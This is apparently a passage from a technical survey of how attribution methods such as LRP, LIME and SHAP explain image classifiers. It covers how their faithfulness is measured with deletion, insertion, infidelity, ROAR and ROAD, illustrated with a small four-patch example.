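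Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, found the same problem in many methods that work backwards through the network, including LRP with widely used rules. The maps these methods produced were largely independent of the layers closest to the output. With the z⁺ rule, for example, this happens because each layer multiplies the relevance by a table of non-negative shares, and multiplying many such tables together tends to produce nearly the same pattern whatever relevance enters at the output.

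For example, suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 0.6 of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 0.4 to the other one. If all the relevance starts at the left unit, then after three layers the left unit has 0.504 and the right unit has 0.496. If it all starts at the right unit, these values are swapped. The maps for two different classes would therefore be almost identical, and so would the maps before and after randomising the layers above.

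With the basic rule, shares can be negative. Suppose each unit passes 1.5 times its relevance to the unit directly below it and -0.5 times its relevance to the other. A relevance of 1 at the left unit then becomes 4.5 and -3.5 after three layers, and starting at the right unit reverses the two values. The classes are now easy to tell apart, but the values are much larger in magnitude than the score being explained and grow with every layer.

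Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) criticised the test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They observed that it ranks methods differently from tests that measure how the score responds to changes in the image. They also showed that uninformative, noisy maps easily do well on it, since two noisy maps rarely resemble each other. Finally, they argued that a faithful map should keep some of its old pattern after the top layers are randomised, because the lower layers' outputs stay the same and units with large outputs will probably still contribute strongly to the new score. In the extreme case, a pixel that feeds only inactive units has no influence on the score at that image, whatever the weights above them.

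These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change, but they don't answer the finding of Sixt and colleagues. If a rule gives nearly the same map for "4" and "9", the map can't explain why the network preferred one to the other, and we can see this without randomising any weights.

Maess and colleagues treat the problem as a matter of degree. They collect the shares that every class sends to every pixel in one large matrix and examine its singular values, which state how strongly the matrix amplifies different patterns of relevance. A large first singular value allows noise to grow. If all the others are near zero, the maps for all classes are rescaled copies of one another. They also prove that the gamma rule limits the total absolute relevance in the map to the starting amount times, for each layer, a factor of

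1 + 2c / (1 - c + γ)

where c is the largest ratio of negative to positive contributions at any active unit in the layer. Unit A in the four-patch network has c = 2/3 if the bias counts. The factor is 5 at γ = 0, which matches the absolute shares of 1, 1, 1 and 2 in the epsilon row, and 2 at γ = 1.

They tested the rule on 100 images each from MNIST and ImageNet. Raising γ made the maps less noisy but also less specific to the class, and the measure that combines both properties was highest at γ = 0.04 on both datasets. (They call the lack of noise "stability", which is different from the stability under small image changes defined earlier.) But γ = 0.3 did best on ImageNet in a test that removes the top-ranked pixels first and records how far the score falls. Elsewhere they give 0.3 as an example of a value so high that the maps may no longer distinguish between classes. A map can evidently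 highlight pixels that matter to the score without showing which class they support, so the best γ depends on what the map is for.

### Averages of LRP maps

Some users average the maps of many altered copies of an image, with added noise or shifted colours. This brings random draws back into LRP, so the number of copies matters again. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, prove that the error shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, for gradients and LRP alike. The constants differ. For gradients, the bound grows with the size of the network's weights, while for the alpha-beta rule it depends only on β and the number of layers n. The range of possible values is 1 if β = 0, and otherwise

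2^(n-1) (1 + 2β) (1 + β)^(n-1)

For ten layers and β = 1, this is already 786,432, so the guarantee is practically useless there. With β = 0, about 185 copies are enough to bring a pixel's average to within 0.1 of its true mean with 95% probability. But relevance adds up to 1 in this analysis, so the 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 image get about 0.00002 each on average, which is far smaller than an error of 0.1.

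The experiments are more useful than the bounds. Binder and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks, computed two separate averages of 25 to 100 maps for each image, and measured the distance between them. The typical distance was about 70 to 78,000 times larger for the squared gradient than for the alpha-beta rule, mostly because the two methods produce numbers on different scales. After they rescaled the averages to the same length, the distance for the gradient was 2.1 to 5.1 times that for β = 0, and only 0.9 to 2.2 times that for β = 1. Averaged LRP maps therefore stabilize modestly faster in most cases.

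Binder and colleagues also think their result explains why randomising the upper layers changes LRP maps so little, since large weights can't inflate the relevance. This can only be part of the explanation, because a limit on the size of the relevance doesn't determine which pixels receive it.

### A rule based on magnitude

Vukadin, Afrić and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Attribution-Based Neural Network Explainability through Relative Absolute Magnitude Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, object that the z⁺ rule ignores how large a unit's contributions were before they cancelled. Their example has two inputs, both 1, and two hidden units. The first unit receives 2 and -1, the second receives -5 and 6, and the output adds the two units. Both units have a total of 1, so the z⁺ rule gives each input half of the relevance. Their rule, absLRP, divides each positive contribution by the absolute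 value of the unit's total:

R(i←j) = z_ij⁺ / (|z_j| + ε) × R_j

The inputs now get shares of 0.25 and 0.75, because 6 is three times as large as 2.

Whether this is more faithful depends on what the numbers are meant to predict. If the hidden units are ReLUs, removing the first input raises the score from 2 to 6, and removing the second leaves it at 2. The Shapley values are -1 and 3. The new shares also favour the second input, but neither rule shows that the first mostly lowers the score. The rule also doesn't conserve relevance. In the four-patch network, unit A would pass its full relevance to each of three patches, giving the same proportions as the epsilon rule.

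absLRP also starts the backward pass differently. It gives the chosen class a relevance of 1 and each other class -1/N, where N is the number of classes. This subtracts much of the pattern that the classes share, which is a sensible response to the finding of Sixt and colleagues. Vukadin and colleagues report clear advantages over existing methods for three networks on ImageNet and PascalVOC, another photograph collection. However, the overall score behind this comparison is one that they introduce in the same paper.

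### Vision transformers

The rules above were made for units that multiply their inputs by fixed weights. A vision transformer divides the image into square patches and repeatedly mixes information between them. It computes the weights for this mixing, called attention weights, from the image, so it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the pixels. If an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 2, the result is 1, but gradient times input assigns 1 to each factor, for a total of 2, so relevance is not conserved.

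Vukadin and colleagues describe two earlier approaches. Ali and others (2022) treat the attention weights as constants, so the value in the example gets the whole 1. This restores conservation, but a pixel that affected the score only by directing attention elsewhere gets no credit. They tested the method on text and graphs, not on images. Chefer and others (2021) compute the relevance of the attention weights with the epsilon rule, multiply it by the gradient, keep the positive part and combine the layers. The resulting map has one number per patch, so a 224 by 224 pixel image with 16 by 16 patches gets a grid of only 14 by 14, which the program then enlarges. They also tried the z⁺ rule throughout the transformer, with poor results.

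absLRP continues down to single pixels. It runs a separate backward pass for each factor in a product and adds up the results, so it also gives credit for the attention weights. In the small example, both factors would receive the full relevance, and the total would again be 2. It treats some quantities as constants as well, such as the mean and variance with which the network rescales its values between layers. An LRP map of a transformer thus depends on these decisions in addition to the choice of rule.

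## How faithfulness is measured on images

The parameter-randomisation test alters the network and checks whether the map changes. Most measures of faithfulness instead leave the network unchanged, alter the image, and compare the new score with the score expected from the map. The table lists the main ones. ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) is the exception because it trains new networks.

| Measure | What the evaluator does | Good result |
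|---|---|---|
| Deletion, most relevant first | removes pixels from the highest attribution down | the score falls quickly |
| Deletion, least relevant first | removes pixels from the lowest attribution up | the score falls slowly |
| Insertion | adds pixels to an empty or blurred image, highest attribution first | the score rises quickly |
| Sensitivity-n | removes random sets of n features | each set's attributions add up to the drop in score |
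| Infidelity | makes random changes to the image | small errors in the predicted change in score |
| ROAR | removes the top pixels from all training images and retrains | the new network is much less accurate |
| ROAD | removes the top pixels, fills the gaps from their surroundings, and keeps the network | the network's accuracy falls quickly |

### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) summarises a deletion curve, plotted against the fraction of pixels removed, by the area under it. A smaller area is better for deletion, and a larger area is better for insertion.

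SHAP, the z⁺ rule of LRP, and LIME with its default kernel width all rank patch 4 of the four-patch image first. Epsilon-LRP and LIME with a very narrow kernel rank it last. With a black baseline, the two rankings give these scores.

| Patches removed | Order 4, 1, 2, 3 | Order 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Area under the curve | 0.44 | 0.56 |

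The order with patch 4 first does better, but neither order is the best possible. The best order removes patch 3 and then patch 4, which lowers the score to 0.5 and then to 0, for an area of 0.31. A map that gives patches 1 to 3 the same attribution can't produce this order, because patch 4 has to rank between them. The attributions 0, 0, 1 and 0.5 produce it and get the best deletion score, although they come from switching on the patches in an arbitrary order and violate symmetry. A map scores better on deletion when it ranks one member of a cooperating group high and the others low.

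Another common summary is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which Samek and others used in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015):

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × average over images of Σ [f(x₀) - f(xₖ)], for k = 1 to L

Here x₀ is the original image, xₖ is the image after k removals, and L is the last step counted. When the evaluator removes the most relevant pixels first, a higher AOPC is better. The choice of L can reverse a ranking. In the four-patch image, the order 1, 2, 3, 4 has a higher AOPC than the order 4, 1, 2, 3 at L = 1 (0.5 against 0.25). The two orders tie at L = 2, and the second has the higher AOPC at L = 4 (1.0 against 0.9).

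With the same baseline, removing the least relevant pixels first gives the insertion curve in reverse, because both procedures keep the top-ranked pixels. The insertion area is 0.56 when patch 4 is ranked first and 0.44 when it is ranked last. The asymmetric map that was best at deletion also scores only 0.44.

These curves depend only on the order of the features. SHAP and wide-kernel LIME get the same result here, although LIME's coefficients don't add up to the score. A LIME explanation that reports only five of sixty superpixels doesn't rank the other 55, so the evaluator has to use their unreported coefficients or order them arbitrarily.

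### Sensitivity-n and infidelity

Sensitivity-n also uses the sizes of the attributions. Ancona and colleagues define it as satisfied when, for every set of n features, their attributions add up to the drop in score from removing those features together. When n is the total number of features, this property is called completeness.

No attribution map of the four-patch image can satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n. Sensitivity-1 requires attributions of 1, 1, 1 and 0.5, which add up to 3.5, while Sensitivity-4 requires them to add up to 1.5. Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the five methods they study satisfies Sensitivity-n for every n unless the model behaves linearly, because one number per feature can't represent interactions between features.

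They therefore measure how closely a method approaches it. For each of about a thousand inputs per dataset, they draw 100 random sets of n features and compute the correlation between the summed attributions and the actual drops, where 1 is best. Using every possible set in the four-patch image gives the following.

| n | SHAP and wide-kernel LIME | Epsilon-LRP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | -1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | -1 |
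| 3 | 1 | -1 |

Epsilon-LRP predicts the effect of single removals perfectly here but correlates negatively with the effect of larger ones, while SHAP and LIME do the opposite. Ancona and colleagues found a milder form of this pattern in real networks. Occlusion, which removes one feature at a time and records the drop, did best for small n, but its correlation fell steadily as n grew. For larger sets they recommend Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP. A study that reports only one value of n therefore favours some methods over others. The correlation also doesn't depend on scale, which is why LIME scores as well as SHAP in the table.

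Infidelity does take scale into account. Yeh and others proposed it in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019). For a map φ and a random change I to the image x, it is

INFD = E[(φ·I - (f(x) - f(x - I)))²]

The product φ·I is the drop in score that the map predicts, and the second term is the actual drop. Lower infidelity is better, and zero means every prediction was correct. The evaluator chooses the distribution of I, and the table gives the infidelity of three maps of the four-patch image under three different distributions.

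| Random change | Epsilon-LRP | SHAP | LIME, wide kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| one random patch off | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| each patch off with probability 1/2 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| all patches off | 4 | 0 | 0.06 |

Epsilon-LRP is best in the first row and worst in the other two. SHAP is perfect in the last row because it satisfies completeness. LIME does worse than SHAP in the second row even though it fits its surrogate to exactly these masks. This is because the surrogate predicts 1.0 for the full image, whereas infidelity measures drops from the true score of 1.5. The best map for the second row is 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.70, with an infidelity of 0.11.

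Yeh and others show that many existing methods each minimise infidelity for some kind of change to the image. This unifies the methods, but it also means that the choice of change can decide which method scores best. Infidelity also penalises maps rescaled for display, and maps from LRP rules that don't conserve relevance, even when they rank the pixels well.

### Images the network has never seen

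Like LIME and SHAP, these tests run the network on images that differ from its training data. If the score falls, the network may have lost evidence it was using, or it may be reacting to the fill. A fill can also add evidence. For example, Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier might mistake an oval piece of a photograph on a plain canvas for a balloon.

They therefore start insertion from a blurred image, so that the inserted pieces don't create sharp edges. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often reconstruct small blurred areas from their surroundings. Because the two scores use different baselines, the insertion curve is no longer the reverse of a deletion curve.

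Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues stop deletion after half of the pixels to limit the problem (*On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods*, 2023). In the four-patch image, stopping there would produce the tie at L = 2.

### Rankings that depend on the fill

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested how much it matters what replaces the deleted pixels (the fill). They computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using a ResNet50, a standard convolutional network. They compared eleven fills, including zero, average colours, noise, shuffled pixels, and images with scrambled frequencies. Their deletion and insertion tests covered about 14,000 explanations for this network and 6,000 for a vision transformer.

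The ranking of methods by deletion changed greatly with the fill. The ranking by insertion was much steadier for the ResNet50, though less so for the transformer. But this steadiness is poor evidence that insertion is reliable. Picard and colleagues measured each altered image's unfamiliarity as its distance to the nearest known image in the network's internal features. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from unfamiliar images, whereas most of the deletion score came from more familiar ones. Insertion may therefore mainly reward methods that quickly bring an unfamiliar image closer to known ones in the network's features.

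The four-patch image shows how a fill can reverse a ranking.

| Fill | Area, order 4, 1, 2, 3 | Area, order 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| black (0) | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| grey (0.5) | 0.78 | 0.72 |

SHAP ranks patch 4 first with a black baseline and last with a grey one, so it scores better when its baseline matches the test's fill. SHAP therefore has an advantage in a study that computes it with a black baseline and evaluates it by blacking out pixels. LIME has the same advantage when its altered copies of the image use the test's fill. Most LRP rules give no relevance to zero-valued pixels, which also suits a test that sets pixels to zero.

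Picard and colleagues prove that the best method depends on the fill, even for a linear model. If the fill is zero, removing a feature changes the score by its weight times its value, so the best order follows gradient times input. If the evaluator instead adds random noise between 0 and 1, the average change depends only on the weight. This noise is positive on average, so it raises the score most where the weight is largest, and ordering features from lowest to highest gradient gives the smallest deletion area. Picard and colleagues get the sign wrong here and conclude that the plain gradient is optimal. Their broader conclusion still holds, because the two fills require different orders.

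One study looked for a fill to replace removed pixels that would remove information without making images unfamiliar to the network. It found that common fills that did better on one aim did worse on the other. A ResNet50 confidently assigned classes to images that consisted only of a fill. The study proposed generating a fill for each network by searching for an image that brings the inputs to the network's last layer close to zero. This fill balanced the two aims better than the common ones, but that doesn't show that the resulting ranking of explanation methods is correct.

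Blücher and others proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to get more consistent rankings. Picard and colleagues later tested this difference with 12 methods and 10 fills and found that it also depended on the fill. They suspect that the original test looked stable because it lacked fills that remove much information.

### Retraining, and filling gaps from their surroundings

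Hooker and others proposed ROAR in 2019 to address the problem of unfamiliar images. The evaluator computes a map for every training image, removes the top-ranked pixels, and trains a new network with the same structure and initialisation on the altered images. Because the new network was trained on such images, a fall in its accuracy should reflect lost information rather than unfamiliar input. A method scores better when accuracy falls further.

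The usual objection to ROAR is that the retrained network it tests is different from the original. Suppose every scan from one hospital carries the hospital's stamp in two corners, and the original network relies only on the left stamp. A faithful map marks the left stamp. Once that stamp is removed, the retrained network can learn to use the right one and stay just as accurate, so ROAR would score the faithful map poorly. ROAR measures whether the marked pixels contain information that the rest of the image lacks, which depends on the data as much as on the original network. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their framework for faithfulness measures because it changes the model.

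The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. If a map marks all the strokes of a handwritten 4 and those pixels are filled with grey, the altered image shows a grey 4 on a black background. A new network trained on such images can learn to recognise the 4, so maps that trace the object precisely can score badly.

ROAR also evaluates a method over a whole dataset, so it can't test an individual map. It needs a map for every training image, and the computation this takes varies widely between methods. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so LIME with 1,000 perturbed copies per image would need 50 million classifier evaluations before any retraining, while LRP needs one forward and one backward pass per image.

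ROAD (Remove and Debias), which Rong and others proposed in 2022, keeps the original network and hides the gaps better. It fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. For example, two missing pixels between values of 0.2 and 0.8 become about 0.4 and 0.6. This removes the gap's sharp outline, so its shape is harder to detect and the image looks less unusual. The test also takes far less computation because the network isn't retrained.

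However, filling removed areas from their surroundings can restore the evidence, much as LIME's mean-colour baseline can leave it in place. In the four-patch image, whose patches all have the same value, the score wouldn't fall until no patches were left to average. Picard and colleagues raise a similar objection to generative fills. If a network recognises a husky by the snow behind it, a generative model will probably fill the missing background with more snow. ROAD therefore seems best suited to maps that mark small, scattered areas, and it may understate the importance of large uniform regions, including many of LIME's superpixels.

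### Measures that disagree with one another

Picard and colleagues' result extends a finding by Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), who tested the measures themselves in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. They used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and a convolutional network with 86% accuracy. They compared DeepSHAP, gradient times input (which equals epsilon-LRP in their network), the size of the gradient, and deep Taylor decomposition, a backward method related to LRP that gives only positive relevance. They added an edge detector, which does not use the network, as a control. They replaced up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels with either the dataset's mean or random colours.

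When the most relevant pixels were removed first, gradient times input ranked first if the removed pixels were filled with the mean, and DeepSHAP ranked first if they were filled with random colours. Removing the least relevant pixels first reversed the ranking, so that the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, DeepSHAP came third, and gradient times input came last.

They offer two reasons for the reversal. First, edge-like maps give low relevance to large areas of flat colour, and replacing those areas with the mean colour removes little information. Second, for DeepSHAP and gradient times input, "least relevant" meant the pixels with the most negative attributions, and removing these first lowered the score more than removing random ones. This seems to happen mainly when the network is nearly certain and its probability can hardly rise. On the 1,600 images where its confidence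 was at most 0.8, the same methods did better than random.

Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether a measure ranks the methods consistently from image to image. They used Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for chance agreement. The highest value was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector. Values below 0.65 usually count as unreliable. An average over thousands of images can therefore be very precise and still not reliably indicate which method to trust for the next image.

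In the same study, DeepSHAP's AOPC values with the most and the least relevant pixels removed first had a correlation of 0.77 across images. A good map should have a high AOPC in the first test and a low one in the second, so the positive correlation more likely means that some images lose their class easily whichever pixels are removed first than that the two tests agree. A third measure, the correlation between each pixel's attribution and the drop from removing only that pixel, had no correlation with the first test for DeepSHAP.

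These results come from one network and one dataset, and Tomsett and colleagues present them as an illustration of what can go wrong. Xu-Darme and colleagues give a more extreme case, using 50 photographs and a ResNet50. They made a fake map that is 1 everywhere except in one corner. Average Drop measures how much the network's score falls when an image keeps only what the map highlights, and the fake map got a perfect result because it keeps nearly the whole image. The map did badly on Deletion, where lower is better, scoring 24.3 against 3.8 for the best method.

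### Comparing superpixel maps with pixel maps

LIME gives one score to a whole superpixel, while LRP and GradientSHAP give one to each pixel, so comparing them after removing the same number of pixels is unfair. An image of 224 by 224 pixels divided into 60 superpixels has about 836 pixels in each. An evaluator who removes 1% of the pixels, or about 502, can take them from the most sensitive points anywhere in the image when using a pixel map. With a LIME map, the evaluator has to take them all from one superpixel, in an arbitrary order because its pixels share one score.

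Removing scattered pixels also affects a network differently from removing a whole region. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that masking pixels independently can have adversarial effects, where slight changes to the image greatly alter the score. The class score of a speckled image may fall while the object is still easy to recognise, which improves the deletion scores of pixel maps. In insertion, scattered pixels form no recognisable object until many have been added, while a superpixel restores a coherent piece of the image.

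Novello, Fel and Vigouroux note in *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) that deletion favours sharp maps and insertion favours spread-out ones. When they used a finer grid in their own method, its deletion score improved from 0.097 to 0.090, but its insertion score worsened from 0.402 to 0.340.

*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) found the same pattern when it compared LIME with epsilon-LRP on 100 images per dataset. On ImageNet, epsilon-LRP scored better on deletion (0.014 against 0.051) and LIME scored better on insertion (0.34 against 0.28). Grain can't fully explain this, since epsilon-LRP scored better on both tests on the small images of MNIST and CIFAR.

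Deletion scores from Xu-Darme and colleagues suggest how much a map's coarseness can affect its score. Four methods with fine, gradient-based maps scored between 3.8 and 6.1. Grad-CAM, which highlights coarse regions using a late layer of the network, scored 13.9. A fixed blob in the centre of every image, which ignores the network, scored 15.9. Grad-CAM scored much closer to the blob than to the fine maps, so the scores seem to reflect coarseness at least as much as faithfulness.

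Petsiuk and colleagues found that LIME performed worse than their own method, RISE, and attributed this to LIME's use of superpixels. RISE averages random masks, weighting each by the classifier's score for the masked image. On ImageNet with a ResNet50, LIME scored 0.122 for deletion and 0.694 for insertion, compared with 0.108 and 0.727 for RISE. But they used 8,000 masks for RISE and only 1,000 for LIME, so the gap may be partly due to sampling noise.

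A fairer comparison scores every map on the same regions. The evaluator adds up each map's attributions within each region, ranks the regions, and removes whole regions in that order. Samek and others ran such a test on 5,040 images, replacing squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random values. Equal squares are preferable to LIME's own superpixels, which would suit LIME better than the other methods. LIME should also compute its coefficients on these squares, because spreading a superpixel's coefficient evenly over its pixels would add detail that LIME didn't compute.

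If the regions differ in size, the evaluator must also account for area. Ranked by total attribution, a region of 400 pixels with a total of 0.4 comes before one of 100 pixels with a total of 0.2, but the smaller region has twice as much attribution per pixel. Ranking by attribution per pixel is fairer when the horizontal axis shows the number of pixels.

Comparing methods on shared square regions also has drawbacks. Positive and negative attributions inside a square cancel, and the test doesn't reward a pixel map for correct detail within the square. Repeating the test with several square sizes shows whether a method's lead depends on the size. A test that keeps each map's original units should at least compare the map with random orderings of those units, which are pixels for LRP and superpixels for LIME, and then compare the methods by their improvement over chance.

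## What local and global attribution say when features are removed repeatedly

LIME, SHAP and LRP all give one number per feature, but *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) points out that a list of attributions does not in itself provide a way to predict an output. Adding the numbers up is a natural way to make a prediction, but it is an extra assumption. It implies, for example, that hiding two regions with attributions of 0.2 and 0.3 should lower the score by 0.5. This is a fair assumption to test because, according to *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022), the idea of contribution behind LRP, DeepLIFT and Shapley values rests on the effect of removing features.

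### One explanation, several removals

The local attributions of the four-patch image are 1, 1, 1 and 0.5. Epsilon-LRP and LIME with a very narrow kernel give the same values. The Shapley values are 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/2, and LIME with equally weighted masks gives 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The table starts from the true score of 1.5 and subtracts the attributions of the missing patches.

| Patches removed | True score | Local prediction | Shapley prediction | Wide-kernel LIME prediction |
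|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | -0.5 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.5 | -1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| all four | 0 | -2 | 0 | 0.25 |

The local attributions are right for one removal and get worse with each further one, while the Shapley values are wrong until the whole group is removed. Patches 1 to 3 together add one point to the score, and removing any of them removes the whole point. More generally, if k patches add a point only when all of them are on, removing any m of them lowers the score by 1, but the local attributions predict a drop of m and the Shapley values predict m/k. With 20 such patches, the Shapley values predict a drop of 0.05 for removing one patch and the local attributions predict a drop of 20 for removing all of them, when the actual drop is 1 in both cases.

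The errors are reversed when patches can replace one another. Suppose a classifier's score is min(1, p1 + p2 + p3), which stays at 1 as long as any of three patches is on. Removing one patch from the full image doesn't change the score, so the local attributions of zero are correct and the Shapley values of 1/3 overestimate the drop. Removing all three patches lowers the score by 1, which is the sum of the Shapley values, while the local attributions still sum to zero.

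A local attribution can also misstate the effect of a single removal. If the constant in the four-patch classifier were -2.5 instead of -2, the score would still fall at a rate of 1 as patch 1 darkened, but only until the patch was half dark, so removing it would lower the score by 0.5. Ancona and colleagues class the rate multiplied by the patch's value as a global attribution because it compares the patch with a baseline of zero, but the rate is still calculated from small changes to the image. Occlusion avoids this error by removing each patch and measuring the drop in the score.

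### Explaining again after each removal

One can compute a new explanation after each removal instead of relying on the first. Once patch 1 is off, patches 2 and 3 can't add anything to the score, and SHAP, LIME, occlusion and epsilon-LRP all attribute 0 to patches 2 and 3 and 0.5 to patch 4. The methods now agree because the remaining score, 0.5 p4, contains no interactions. The input to the ReLU is exactly zero at this point, so brightening a patch would raise the score but darkening it would not, and standard gradient code uses a slope of 0 here.

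Both kinds of attribution therefore lack iterated consistency here. The attributions of patches 2 and 3 fall from 1 to 0 in the local explanation and from 1/3 to 0 in SHAP's. If patch 4 is removed first instead, the attributions of the other three stay the same, because patch 4 doesn't interact with them.

For any method with completeness, there is an exact link between wrong predictions and changing explanations. The old attributions add up to the full image's score minus the baseline score, and the new ones add up to the reduced image's score minus the baseline score. Subtracting one from the other gives

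drop in score = attribution of the removed patch + total fall in the other attributions

Removing patch 1 lowers the output by 1, which equals its old SHAP attribution of 1/3 plus the changes in the other patches' attributions (1/3 + 1/3 + 0). If a patch's old attribution doesn't equal the drop, at least one other attribution has to change.

The insulin example from Zhang and colleagues also fits this equation. Removing test result C lowers the dose by 1 unit instead of the predicted 2, because the attributions of A and B each rise by 0.5. Attributions rise like this when features can replace one another. In the min(1, p1 + p2 + p3) classifier, the Shapley values of the remaining patches rise from 1/3 to 1/2 after one removal, and the last patch's value rises to 1 after two removals.

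The doctor in this example may also want to know what would be different if the patient really didn't have C, in which case results A and B might have changed too. Sarpong and Commey warn against confusing attributions with causal effects, which concern what happens after an outside intervention on a feature. Switching off an input shows how the network responds to that change, but not what the patient's other test results would have been.

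Recomputing the explanation can improve the order of removal. With recomputed local attributions, patch 1 is removed first and patch 4 second, which lowers the score to 0.5 and then to 0. The resulting area of 0.31 matches the best deletion result in the previous section, which no fixed map with equal attributions for patches 1 to 3 can achieve. Recomputed SHAP values still rank patch 4 first, so their area stays at 0.44.

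Adding up the drop at each step also restores completeness. Removing the patches in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 gives drops of 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, which add up to 1.5. But patch 1 is credited with the full drop of 1 only because it was removed first, so symmetry is lost.

The main practical obstacle is the amount of computation required. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, notes that iterative removal is already computationally demanding. Running LIME again after each of 60 removals, with 1,000 masks each time, would take 60,000 classifier evaluations for one photograph.

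### Keeping only the reported features

Keep-and-repeat keeps only the reported features and explains them again, whereas remove-and-repeat takes them away and explains what is left. The table shows keep-and-repeat for SHAP, with ties going to the lower-numbered patch.

| K | Patches kept | Sum of their SHAP values | Score of the reduced image | New SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
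| 2 | 4 and 1 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0 |
| 3 | 4, 1 and 2 | 1.17 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0 and 0 |
| 4 | all | 1.5 | 1.5 | unchanged |

A longer explanation isn't always more consistent. With K = 1, the global explanation reproduces itself exactly, although it omits the patches responsible for two thirds of the score. With K = 2 or 3, it includes patches without the others they depend on, so they lose their credit when the explanation is recomputed. In contrast, the local ranking for K = 3 selects patches 1 to 3, which together score 1.0, and a new local explanation again gives each of them 1.

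Comparing only which features are selected would hide these failures. A region already at the baseline can't receive attribution in the new explanation, so keep-and-repeat with the same K tends to return the same list, while in remove-and-repeat the old and new lists can hardly overlap. The comparison has to use the attribution values of the remaining features. A LIME user also has to keep the original superpixels, since blacking out regions could change the segmentation.

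On real images, the reported features may be a small part of the image. In the MNIST test in *c-Eval* (2019), for example, every method except LIME reports 10% of the pixels, about 78 of 784.

Some explanation methods search for a sufficient set directly. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) describes abductive explanations, which are minimal sets of features that guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. If the four-patch classifier outputs "yes" at scores of 1 or more, the only such set for the full image is patches 1 to 3. If it outputs "yes" at 0.4 or more, patch 4 alone is also sufficient. A related approach, formal feature attribution, combines all these sets into importance scores. Both approaches explain the predicted class rather than the size of the score, so they can't be used to predict how far the score falls when features are removed.

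A limited search found no published experiments that apply LIME, SHAP or LRP to an image, alter the image based on the explanation, and then apply the same method again. Such experiments seem to be rare. Zhang and colleagues illustrate inconsistency with SHAP's explanations of one movie review before and after deleting a word. One example isn't enough to tell how often such inconsistency occurs, and results may differ between text and images.

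### Ancona and colleagues' test on MNIST

Ancona and colleagues provide better evidence on how well a single explanation predicts the effects of many removals. They measured Sensitivity-n, the agreement between the summed attributions of removed features and the actual drop in the network's output, on two kinds of MNIST network. One kind had two fully connected layers of 512 units, and the other had two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 128 units. They trained each kind once with each of four activation functions (ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and softplus), and all eight networks reached between 97.9% and 99.1% accuracy.

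They compared gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, epsilon-LRP, DeepLIFT and single-pixel occlusion, removing anywhere from one pixel to about 80% of the image. Pixel values ranged from -1 for the background to 1 for the strokes, and removal set a pixel to 0. Because this also changed background pixels, they could receive credit, unlike in a SHAP map with a black baseline.

Occlusion was perfect at n = 1 by construction, and despite its decline for larger n, its correlation remained rather high for medium-sized sets in the simpler models. The behaviour of the other methods depended on the activation function:

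- Epsilon-LRP matched gradient times input with ReLU and failed with sigmoid or softplus, for the reasons given in the section on LRP.
- In the fully connected tanh network, gradient times input was closer to occlusion than the other gradient-based methods were.
- DeepLIFT stayed close to Integrated Gradients, so it can serve as a faster approximation.

For a handwritten 0 and a sigmoid network, Integrated Gradients highlighted the empty centre of the digit and occlusion did not. Ancona and colleagues removed each method's top-ranked pixels one after another. The pixels chosen by occlusion changed the score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, those chosen by Integrated Gradients had the larger effect. The researchers suggest that removing any one central pixel has little effect, but removing several together has a large one.

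This supports the four-patch calculation, but it is a weak test of interactions because the pixel sets were random. A random set of 10 pixels contains both pixels of a given pair only about once in 6,800 draws, while a set of 392 contains both a quarter of the time. The study also didn't test LIME, SHAP or any other LRP rule, and it never recomputed an explanation after a removal.

Their proof that none of these methods can be right for every n exempts only linear models. This is slightly too strict, because the removals only have to be free of interactions. For f = x1² + x2², the two occlusion values add up to the joint drop even though the model isn't linear.

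### The trade-off between efficiency and consistency

The theorem by Zhang and colleagues in the first section concerns the 2^n versions of an image with n features, one for each combination of present and absent features. No simple function can both explain every version (consistency) and match the classifier's score on each (efficiency), unless the classifier is itself simple enough to count as an explanation. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a consistent and efficient linear explanation of a classifier that is linear in its patches.

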